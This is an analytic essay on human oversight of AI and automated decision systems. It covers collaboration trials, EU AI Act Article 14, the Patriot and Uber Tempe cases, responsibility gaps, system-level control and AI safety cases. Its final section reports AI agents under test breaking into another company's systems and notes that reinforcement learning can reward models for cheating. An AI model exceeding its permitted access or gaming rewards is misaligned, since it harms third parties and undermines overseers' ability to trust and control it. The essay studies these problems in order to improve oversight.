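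The effect also depends on the question. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Using GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case.

*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial that changed how clinicians and AI worked together. Seventy clinicians used a customised GPT system that assessed each case itself, then set out where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician and commented on both views. Clinicians scored 85 per cent if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 if they gave their own first, compared with 75 with their usual resources. The AI alone scored 90, which did not differ significantly from either group that used it. Making the disagreements explicit may have helped, but the trial did not compare this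 system with an ordinary chatbot, so the improvement may have come from the advice alone.

| Task | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Bird images | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Diagnosis, 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Diagnosis, 70 clinicians | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |

The scores in different rows measure different things. Bird classification was the only task in which people and the AI together did better than either alone, and people alone did better than the AI alone on that task.

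All these tests used prepared material. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 patients, to use the electronic records system with or without a language model. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2 per cent of the patients whose officers had the model and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment, the estimated odds of failure were instead 23 per cent lower with the model, but the confidence interval ranged from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The researchers found no sign that the model did harm, and any benefit was probably modest.

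The Kenyan trial had no group of patients whom the model treated alone, so it could not measure synergy. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that compared assisted care with usual care, and such a comparison cannot show synergy either. Augmentation is the more useful measure where nobody would let the machine work alone, because a hospital that must have a doctor in charge needs to know whether the doctor does better with the system than without it.

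### Working with AI agents

None of these clinical trials asked anyone to supervise an AI agent through a long task. A person working with an agent usually hands over part of the work and sees the result later, so how to divide the job matters more than which answer to choose. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The combinations gained 0.22, with a confidence interval of −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour showed significantly more augmentation and synergy. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because combinations may do well on easily divided tasks for other reasons.

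*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of such work. AI agents searched the literature, screened 15,495 records, read the papers that passed and extracted the figures. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage as what they call a sanity check. Even if a sample of 30 contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 9.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence (0.905³⁰ is roughly 0.05). They also had an agent from a different family of models check a larger sample, but they warn that different models may make similar errors, so the problem of shared errors also arises between two machines. These checks do not show whether the people and agents together produced a better review than either would have alone.

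*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* applies the 2024 findings to systems that carry out research, and concludes that collaboration needs explicit coordination. This conclusion is reasonable, but most of the evidence for it comes from people choosing between a few options after one piece of advice. A scientist supervising an agent may have to find a wrong assumption the agent made hours earlier, and we can infer little about a person's ability to do that from how well they classify birds.

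### Learning, rare failures and larger teams

Average results from short experiments miss much of what people are supposed to contribute. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice, a median of 30 cases and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only ten gave any participants such feedback, without which people can hardly learn when to trust their own judgment over the machine's.

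The estimated synergy was 0.12 in the studies with feedback, compared with −0.17 in those without. When the AI also explained its answers, the estimates were further apart, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation may persuade people whether or not it is sound, and feedback lets them find out if it was. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so these comparisons are between different studies, and even the positive estimates are compatible with no synergy.

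The benefit of learning over months could be larger, or the effect could reverse. A clinician might learn which kinds of case the system gets wrong, but she might also lose the skill she needs to notice its errors, as Woods feared in 1985. The 2026 analysis cannot settle this either, because its estimates do not measure how long-term use affects learning or skill.

Short experiments are also likely to miss rare failures. If a machine fails badly once in 1,000 cases, a participant who sees 30 cases has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing it fail. The Kenyan trial was large enough to record 196 treatment failures, but a danger that arises once in 10,000 consultations would probably have appeared at most once.

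Average accuracy can be higher for the worse arrangement. Suppose a machine makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, one of them fatal, and a person who works with it prevents the fatal error but introduces six minor ones. Accuracy falls from 99 to 98.5 per cent, yet most people would prefer the pair. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that weight errors by their severity. The person might not prevent the fatal error, though, because people who watch a reliable machine tend to stop looking for its mistakes.

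The formula also accounts for only one person. On the Palau, the recorder might miss a bearing taker's error and the plotter might still notice it on the chart. An experiment that paired each sailor with an instrument would measure how often each of them made errors, but it would not capture the checks between sailors, which were most of what kept the ship safe. Extra people do not always help, though. Two clinicians who read the same persuasive explanation may both accept the same mistake, and the second signature then increases confidence in the decision without making it more accurate.

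### A laboratory pairing is not a working system

Researchers who study joint cognitive systems have long objected to judging them by laboratory experiments. Miller and Shattuck (2004), in *A Process Model of Situated Cognition in Military Command and Control*, complain that many experiments use college students and simple tasks that require no experience. They also want to examine more than the final decision. Their model follows information from the surroundings to the sensors, then to the display, and then to what a person notices, understands and expects to happen next. Information can be lost at each stage. If a sensor misses an aircraft, even the most discerning officer cannot find it on the screen, and a score for the officer's decision will not show where the information was lost.

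On this view, the experiments mostly test a poor design. Woods argued in 1985 that advice should help people work out a solution instead of handing them one to accept or reject. He cited studies of people seeking help with computers. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser asked for some facts, thought about them and announced an answer, often to a narrower problem than the one the user had. In the better ones, the two worked out together what the problem was. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) required that users be able to see what automation is doing and will do next, and that they be able to redirect it easily. An experiment in which the machine gives one answer and the person gives another meets neither requirement very well.

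The objection is a fair criticism of the experiments, but it does not show that working systems do better. The Kenyan officers were treating real patients in their own clinics, and the benefit was still too small to detect. The clinicians who received a commentary on each disagreement had something closer to what Woods wanted, but they did not outscore the AI. Woods's side also cannot easily dismiss the test as the wrong one, because Woods himself wrote that a person and a machine together should do better than either could alone. Most of the combinations in these experiments have so far failed to meet that standard.

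## What it takes for one person to oversee a machine

When a person checks a machine's answers, the pair usually does worse than the better of the two would alone. Lawmakers still require such checks because they want someone who can stop the machine before it harms somebody. This kind of oversight, called component-level oversight, requires a particular person to watch the machine, understand what it is doing and be able to overrule it.

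A person overseeing a machine needs information about the case and the machine, the competence to interpret it, enough time, the authority to act, and a reason to disagree when the machine is wrong. Someone who lacks any one of these will rarely correct the machine's decisions, even though they can still approve them all.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text on human oversight. The company that makes a system, its "provider", must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it, the "deployer". Either way, and as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people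 who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for signs of trouble
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 requires the provider to make it possible for a person to do what the list describes. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list does not mention time. Overseeing a system "effectively" arguably requires enough of it, but the provider can't control how many cases a deployer gives each reviewer.

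Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names, and the Act requires only that the overseer be able to stay aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it. For example, a reviewer who has read a provider's on-screen warning may still rely too much on the system when they have 200 cases to finish by five o'clock.

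Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in those fields can do serious harm.

None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

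| Start date | High-risk systems |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Those used in listed fields, including recruitment, credit, education, policing and migration |
| 2 August 2028 | Those in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

The dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. A system already in use on the date that applies to it comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities have a separate rule. A company could therefore buy a recruitment system in November 2027 and use it for years without having to meet Article 14.

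The Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. It weakened a more general duty to make staff competent with AI, but according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), deployers must still ensure that the overseers of high-risk systems are competent. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has issued a guideline on Article 14.

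### Twenty-nine seconds and ten seconds

In an invented example, a benefits office uses an AI system to decide 1,000 claims a day, and a single reviewer has to approve every decision. If she works eight hours without a break, she has about 29 seconds for each claim. If it takes five minutes to read a claim properly, she can read 96 a day, and the office would need ten more reviewers to read the rest.

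She could instead spend 15 seconds on each of 950 claims, which would leave almost five minutes for each of the other 50. But she has to know which 50 need the extra time. If she chooses the ones the system rates as least certain, the mistakes it rates as highly certain will get only 15 seconds each.

Operators of the Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile system, had less time. In the war in Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 and killed three airmen. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, writes that the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training in a highly complex system. (She dates the war to 2004, but the Army report she cites is from 2003.)

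The operators had the authority to stop the missile but too little time, information and competence to use it well. The system also fired unless they vetoed it, so an operator who was still unsure after ten seconds had in effect agreed to fire. On the Vincennes, by contrast, the missiles stayed in their launchers until the captain turned a key. A designer who can't give the overseer more time can at least choose what the system does if the overseer doesn't act.

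### What people do with the power to overrule

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 require that a person have discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. The best-known restriction, in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". Read literally, this wording does not cover decisions approved by a clerk, even one who approves everything the computer proposes. The seven documents that ask for more do not define "meaningful".

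Green then compared the policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that the vast majority of it shows people can't reliably do what the policies expect. One reason is automation bias, which can lead people to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, or to follow the machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, participants monitored gauges while doing a tracking task. Cummings reports that 39 of the 40 followed incorrect directives from an automated aid, although contrary evidence was there for them to check. This was a simple laboratory task, so we can't infer from the figure how often professionals make this mistake, but Green cites studies that found automation bias in experts too. The bias also persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output, so a law that relies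 on people being aware of it may not prevent it.

Police in London showed a similar weakness when they used live facial recognition. They judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as the matches were. The officers had the authority to reject a match, but they evidently lacked the competence to tell correct matches from incorrect ones.

Giving people more information about the machine does not reliably help them oversee it. Green cites experiments from 2021 in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting and correcting its errors. Requiring people to commit to a preliminary answer before they see the machine's is more promising. This helped in some experiments but brought no advantage in the more recent trial with 70 clinicians.

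American judges, by contrast, often use their authority to override algorithms that estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. In several places, this made outcomes worse. Judges overrode the algorithm mostly to detain people it had rated safe to release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

Frequent disagreement with the machine is a poor test of whether oversight is real, though some guidance treats it as a good sign. If the system in the benefits office makes ten mistakes in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer who overrules it 50 times must be wrong at least 40 times. A reviewer who never overrules it lets all ten mistakes through, but someone who only counts overrides would prefer the first.

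Some agencies also make it harder to disagree with the machine by requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override. If each override takes the reviewer ten minutes, correcting all ten mistakes takes 100 minutes and cuts her time for each claim from 29 seconds to 23. The rule may prevent careless overrides, and Green thinks researchers should test it, but it also gives a busy reviewer a reason to agree with the machine.

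Green's conclusion is strongest where a person has to judge whether a machine's prediction is right. It is weaker where the person knows something that the machine wasn't designed to take into account. A judge may accept that a defendant is likely to miss a hearing and still release her because she is the only carer of a small child. A study that scores judges by the accuracy of their predictions would count this as a mistake. Green responds that people who see a risk score tend to give risk more weight than they otherwise would, often without noticing. He mentions one exception to the general pattern, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate managed to override many of their algorithm's errors.

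Green also objects that, even if people were good at overseeing algorithms, an agency could praise an algorithm as more accurate than its staff and then blame a staff member for not catching its mistake. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, which was good reason for the detective to doubt the match but an even better reason for the chief not to use the system. Green would replace individual overseers with oversight by institutions.

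### The test driver in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

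| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could now see her |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent but holds back its brakes for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, and the system still does not brake hard |
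| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer |

The system relabelled Herzberg several times as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent reactions to false alarms and to let the driver take over. After the delay, the system was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the crash, not if it would only make the crash less severe.

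An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which the NTSB thought was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez needed to be watching the road already to use that time, but she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation, but a driver who was already watching would not have had to.

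She had a clear view, adequate training, and a brake pedal she was free to use, but nothing kept her attention on a car that drove itself well enough almost all the time. The NTSB calls this kind of inattention automation complacency and regards it as a predictable result of the work. People become worse at noticing a system's failures as those failures become rarer, and the report concludes that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for them.

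Uber had removed most of the other protections. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking because their radar might interfere with its own equipment. Simulations by Volvo suggest that these features might have prevented the crash or reduced its force. A camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The driving system could not anticipate that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its drivers for this situation and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

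The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's light regulation. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasised Uber's role instead. In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019), he calls the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that did not put safety first.

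The courts, unlike the NTSB, assign blame. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car. They also said she had been looking at a work messaging program while a television show played on her other phone, but the NTSB found that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

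### The moral buffer and the moral crumple zone

Cummings worries that overseers may come to feel too little responsibility. She calls an interface a "moral buffer" if it lets people distance themselves from what they do through it. Her examples include a planning tool for missile strikes whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, and APACHE, a hospital system that predicts when further treatment would be futile. APACHE's designers meant doctors to consult it as one source among several. But if its advice keeps proving accurate, a tired doctor may start to follow it by default, and can then feel that the computer made the decision to end life support.

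The evidence for the moral buffer is mostly indirect. Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority told people to give what they thought were electric shocks. Seventy per cent refused when they could see the victim, but only 35 per cent when the victim was out of sight. This shows that distance matters, but not that a computer screen has the same effect. She also cites interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for errors. Their opinions are weak evidence of how a doctor or an officer behaves.

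The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different danger, that other people will give the overseer too much of the responsibility. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses the title term for cases in which people wrongly attribute an action to someone who had limited control over an automated system. EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system and leaves the nearest human operator to take the blame. According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, her historical cases come from aviation, nuclear energy and automated warfare. In the history of the autopilot, she finds that people kept stressing the pilot's responsibility even as the machine took over more of the flying.

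A moral buffer can make a person feel less responsible for a system's decisions before an accident, and the same person can be in a moral crumple zone afterwards, taking the blame. The reviewer with 29 seconds may feel that the system decides the claims, but her employer may later say that she decided them. In the experiments on teams of one person and an AI system, participants shifted blame towards the person, which suggests that people would be inclined to agree with the employer.

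Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She had little control over how the car drove, but she did control where she looked, and Uber's rules forbade her to use a phone. It was not a mistake to hold her responsible for where she looked. Elish's description fits the outcome of the case better, because only Vasquez faced criminal charges for a death that the NTSB traced to several decisions by her employer.

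### Why have a named person at all?

A person in the right position can refuse to approve a machine's decision. An automated benefits system will apply its rules every time, even to a claimant whose circumstances nobody foresaw. An official with enough time may see that the result is absurd and decline to sign it. The power to refuse matters for blame as well as accuracy, since Storrs-Fox would hold a company culpable for what its AI agents do only if the company has people in such positions.

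A named person can also explain a decision and answer questions about it, although an official who only approved the machine's output may be able to do little more than repeat it. People can also perform better when they know they will have to explain themselves. In a second experiment by Skitka and colleagues, described by Cummings, participants in a simulated flight who had to justify their performance missed fewer problems, followed fewer wrong instructions and did better overall. This is good evidence for telling overseers in advance what they will have to answer for, but it does not justify punishing them for mistakes they had no chance to catch.

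Cummings infers that designers should involve as few people as possible in each decision, because people in groups tend to leave the effort to others. The two-person rule in Article 14 seems to conflict with this advice. It requires the two people to check separately, which stops one from copying the other, but each may still be less careful, expecting the other to catch any mistake.

The best use of a single person may be to hear appeals. Twelve of the policies Green reviewed give people a right to have a human reconsider an automated decision. If 30 of the 1,000 claimants appeal each day and the reviewer does nothing else, she has 16 minutes for each case instead of 29 seconds. The claimant also tells her what the system may have got wrong, which gives her information the system lacked and a reason to disagree with it. Green objects that an appeal comes after the harm, can be slow, and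 puts the burden on people who may not know they can appeal or may lack the means. Nobody would read the other 970 claims, so any mistakes in them would stand unless something else caught them.

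## Oversight as a property of the whole arrangement

System-level oversight includes the other ways a system might catch mistakes in claims that no reviewer reads. On this view, oversight exists when the whole arrangement of people, machines, rules and institutions detects, corrects and learns from errors, no matter which of them does each part. The navigation team on the Palau would meet this standard because the plotter could catch a bearing taker's mistake on the chart, but the Vincennes would not, because a wrong altitude could reach its captain unchecked.

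### A reviewer who does her job well

Suppose a benefits agency uses a program to look for fraud. The program takes each claimant's yearly earnings from tax records, divides them by twelve and compares the result with what the claimant declared each month. It flags 400 people a month. One reviewer reads their files and decides whose payments to suspend. She has 24 minutes for each file, good training and authority to clear anyone, so a check on her alone would find little wrong.

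Yearly averages mislead when earnings are uneven. A fruit picker who earns €9,000 in three summer months and nothing the rest of the year has an average of €750 a month. If she claims benefits in January and truthfully declares no income, the program flags €750 as undeclared. Suppose 200 of the 400 flagged people are honest claimants like her. The reviewer clears 100 of them because their files show that their work was seasonal. The reviewer suspends benefits for the other 100, along with the 200 people who did hide income. Of the 100 honest people suspended, 30 appeal and 24 win, so each month 76 honest people lose their benefits for good.

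An inspector who rereads the files will agree with nearly all of her decisions, because the payslips that would prove her wrong are not in them.

### Finding the broken loop

Leveson, the safety engineer who objected to Hollnagel's picture of her profession, set out a model of accidents in 2004 and developed it in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*. She treats an accident as a failure of control, even if no part has broken. Hollnagel and Woods studied control mostly in control rooms and cockpits, but Leveson's diagrams also include the levels above, from managers and regulators up to the legislature. Each level sets limits on the level below and needs feedback about whether those limits work. Each controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of what it controls, and makes mistakes when the model stops matching reality. An inspector therefore asks what each level is supposed to prevent,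 what it can do to prevent it, and how it would find out that it had failed.

Leveson applied the model to Walkerton, a town in Ontario where contaminated drinking water killed seven people and made more than 2,000 ill in May 2000. Four years earlier, the province had handed water testing to private laboratories without requiring them to tell health officials about bad results. The laboratory told only the town's water utility, whose manager concealed the findings. Health officials could have warned the town, but they didn't have the test results that would have prompted them to do so.

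The benefits agency has a similar gap. When the tribunal overturns a suspension, its ruling goes to the legal department, which restores the payments and closes the case. Neither the reviewer nor the programmers hear about it, so the program will flag the fruit picker again next winter. The managers count every suspension as a confirmed fraud, so their monthly report shows that the program was right about 300 of the 400 people, or 75 per cent, when it was right about only half of them.

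The Australian government made much the same mistake with real people in its Robodebt scheme. Between 2015 and 2019 it averaged benefit recipients' yearly incomes and demanded repayment of hundreds of thousands of supposed debts. Tribunal members repeatedly found that an averaged income did not prove a debt. The department accepted these rulings in individual cases but kept using the method. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

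If a broken loop explains the harm, everyone at the agency can say they did their own part properly, and nobody seems to be responsible. Leveson adds to the worry, because she thinks looking for someone to blame gets in the way of finding causes. The best reply is to make specific people responsible for each loop. The head of the legal department could have a duty to send every overturned suspension to the program's manager within ten days, and the manager could have a duty to change the program or record why not. It is fairer to blame either of them for neglecting that duty than to blame the reviewer for overlooking payslips she never had. But they need the staff and authority to carry out their duties, or the agency has only moved the moral crumple zone from the reviewer to more senior people.

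### Reasons, and people who understand them

A control structure can work smoothly in the service of the wrong aim. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven deal with aims directly in their 2018 account of meaningful human control, a phrase that was already common in debates about autonomous weapons although few people agreed on its meaning. They adapted a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions, in the sense that responsibility requires, when the actions come from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a whole system, operators included, and set two conditions:

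- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them answerable for those effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch each decision. Lift doors that reopen when they touch a hand respond to the passengers' interest in not being hurt, without anyone standing by to press a button.

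In the invented case, suppose parliament allowed suspensions in order to stop people who cheat, and meant the agency to deal with honest mistakes by letter. The program responds only to a gap between two figures, and the reviewer's instructions are only to check whether the gap is real. A widower who mistakenly enters his pension in the wrong box creates a real gap, so she suspends his payments. She has followed her instructions, but the arrangement has failed to track parliament's reason for allowing suspensions.

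Tracing reveals a different defect. The supplier built the program to help the agency decide whom to telephone, but a new director later began using it for suspensions. The supplier's engineers know how often the program is wrong, but they think a mistake leads only to one needless phone call. The director knows how serious a mistake is but has never asked how often the program makes one. Testing the reviewer would not reveal that nobody knows both the error rate and the consequences, because this gap results from decisions made far above her.

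The tracing condition requires a person who understands the system, but a system can perform well without one. The Palau's team fixed the ship's position reliably even though nobody was aware of everything going on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want such a person so that someone can answer for the system, which is also their reply to the worry about thinning responsibility.

The tracking condition is harder to apply because it depends on which reasons count as relevant. A finance minister may want savings, a social affairs minister may want nobody to go hungry, and the program can't respond fully to both. Under the philosophers' account, an inspector should ask whose reasons the system follows, but the account doesn't specify how closely the system must follow them or whose reasons should take priority.

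### Proof before use

Green would have stopped the agency earlier. He thinks a public body should have to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that any human oversight of it works, before using the algorithm for important decisions. He does not want to take people out of such decisions, but he wants officials to assume that human oversight is ineffective until there is evidence that it works.

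He would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by the police, because greater accuracy would not remove his objections. For the rest, officials should ask how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. Trustworthiness depends on rigorous testing for the specific task and on openness about the algorithm's code and data.

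| | Little need for judgement | Great need for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Establishing fraud takes judgement, because fraud involves an intention to deceive. A program that averages seasonal wages is also not trustworthy. The agency's decision therefore belongs in the top right-hand cell, and Green would leave it to people.

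Even with a better program, the agency would have to test how people use it, first with members of the public in a laboratory, which costs little, and then with its own staff. Suppose the agency gives reviewers 100 old files on honest claimants whom the program had flagged. Reviewers who see the program's fraud score clear 50 of them, and reviewers who don't see it clear 70. The score has drawn the first group's attention to the gap in the figures and away from everything else. Someone who studied only a reviewer who sees the score would find that she clears half of the honest claimants, and might conclude that she needs more training. Only a comparison of the two ways of arranging the work would show that the score on her screen is part of the problem.

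The agency would be judging its own work, since it chooses the files, runs the trial and writes the report, and its director wants the savings. Green therefore requires the agency to publish its justification and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the council's consent, after a public meeting, before they use surveillance technology. Another is the American procedure in which federal agencies publish draft rules, invite comments and respond to them, and courts can check that they did.

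This meets only part of the objection. Councillors may not understand the trial, or may want the savings as much as the director does, and fraud suspects get little public sympathy. Green admits that getting the public properly involved is still an open problem. But his scheme leaves a written justification with officials' names on it, so a later dispute can address whether they should have adopted the program as well as how the reviewer used it.

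### How an inspector could measure the whole

An inspector can test one reviewer in an afternoon, whereas a whole arrangement has many parts and no obvious edge. Critics can fairly say that "the system as a whole catches errors" is a standard almost anyone can claim to meet. The claim becomes easier to test if the inspector follows one kind of error from beginning to end. Let *F* be the number of honest people the program flags in a month, *r* the share of them whom the reviewer clears, *a* the share of those wrongly suspended who appeal, and *w* the share of these appeals that succeed. Then:

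honest people who stay suspended = *F* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *aw*)

The agency has *F* = 200, *r* = 0.5, *a* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.8, which gives 76. Changing one thing at a time gives:

| Change | Honest people who stay suspended each month |
|---|---|
| None | 76 |
| Hide the score, so that the reviewer clears 70 per cent | 46 |
| Send a clearer letter, so that 60 per cent appeal | 52 |
| Tell the programmers about lost appeals, so that they remove half the wrong flags | 38 |

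Repairing the loop gives the biggest improvement in this example, without any change to the reviewer. With other numbers the ranking of improvements would be different, and the formula assumes that how well each stage works doesn't depend on the others. If the tribunal mostly caught the easy mistakes, a better reviewer would leave it with harder ones and *w* would fall.

To find *F*, somebody has to investigate a random sample of flagged cases afresh, using payslips. A sample of 100 would give the share of honest people to within about ten percentage points. The inspector would also need a sample of people the program did not flag, because reviewers never see the fraud it misses. Sampling works badly for rare disasters, which may not happen once in ten years of records, so that part of the objection stands. For those, an inspector can only run drills and check that warnings reach someone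 who acts on them.

### When the score is the decision

On 7 December 2023, in a case about Germany's main credit agency, SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder to avoid EU data protection law's limits on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk sign them. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When asked how it had worked out the applicant's credit score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

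The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost all consumer loan applications from people with low scores. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant an explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

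In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that scores how likely defendants are to be arrested again, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because judges have no reason to consult a score that may not change any sentence, and if it may change one, their discretion does not remove the court's worries about the program's errors.

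SCHUFA moves the law some way towards the system-level view, since the judges looked at how two organisations worked together and not only at who decided last. But the Court gave no figure for what counts as strong reliance, so it is unclear whether a reviewer who suspends three-quarters of the people flagged would meet the test. The law also allows automated decisions in several situations, such as when legislation authorises them with suitable safeguards. Where the decisions rest on a contract or on consent, the person affected can demand human intervention, but that safeguard again depends on a reviewer with many cases to get through.

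In a later case, decided in February 2025, the same Court ruled on a phone company's refusal to give an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the process had actually used her data, and that a mathematical formula was not enough. Such an explanation can also repair a broken loop. If the agency had to tell the fruit picker that it had averaged her summer wages, she could tell it what was wrong.

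Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied SCHUFA within two weeks of the ruling, in a dispute over a program that the national employment service used to sort job seekers. According to Green, the service praised the program for its objectivity but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics complained. The court sent the case back for findings on how far the program's result determined what the counsellors did.

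### Safety cases for training AI

Aircraft makers and nuclear plant operators have long had to argue, under a rule like Green's, that the dangers they create are under control. Their written argument is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case covers the whole arrangement, so the claim that "a trained operator will notice" needs evidence like every other claim in it.

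In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, but it can also reward the model for cheating. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

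OpenAI's guidelines combine several layers so that no single one has to be perfect. The layers are training the model to behave as intended, limiting what it can reach, monitoring what it does, and investigating incidents afterwards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's later use.

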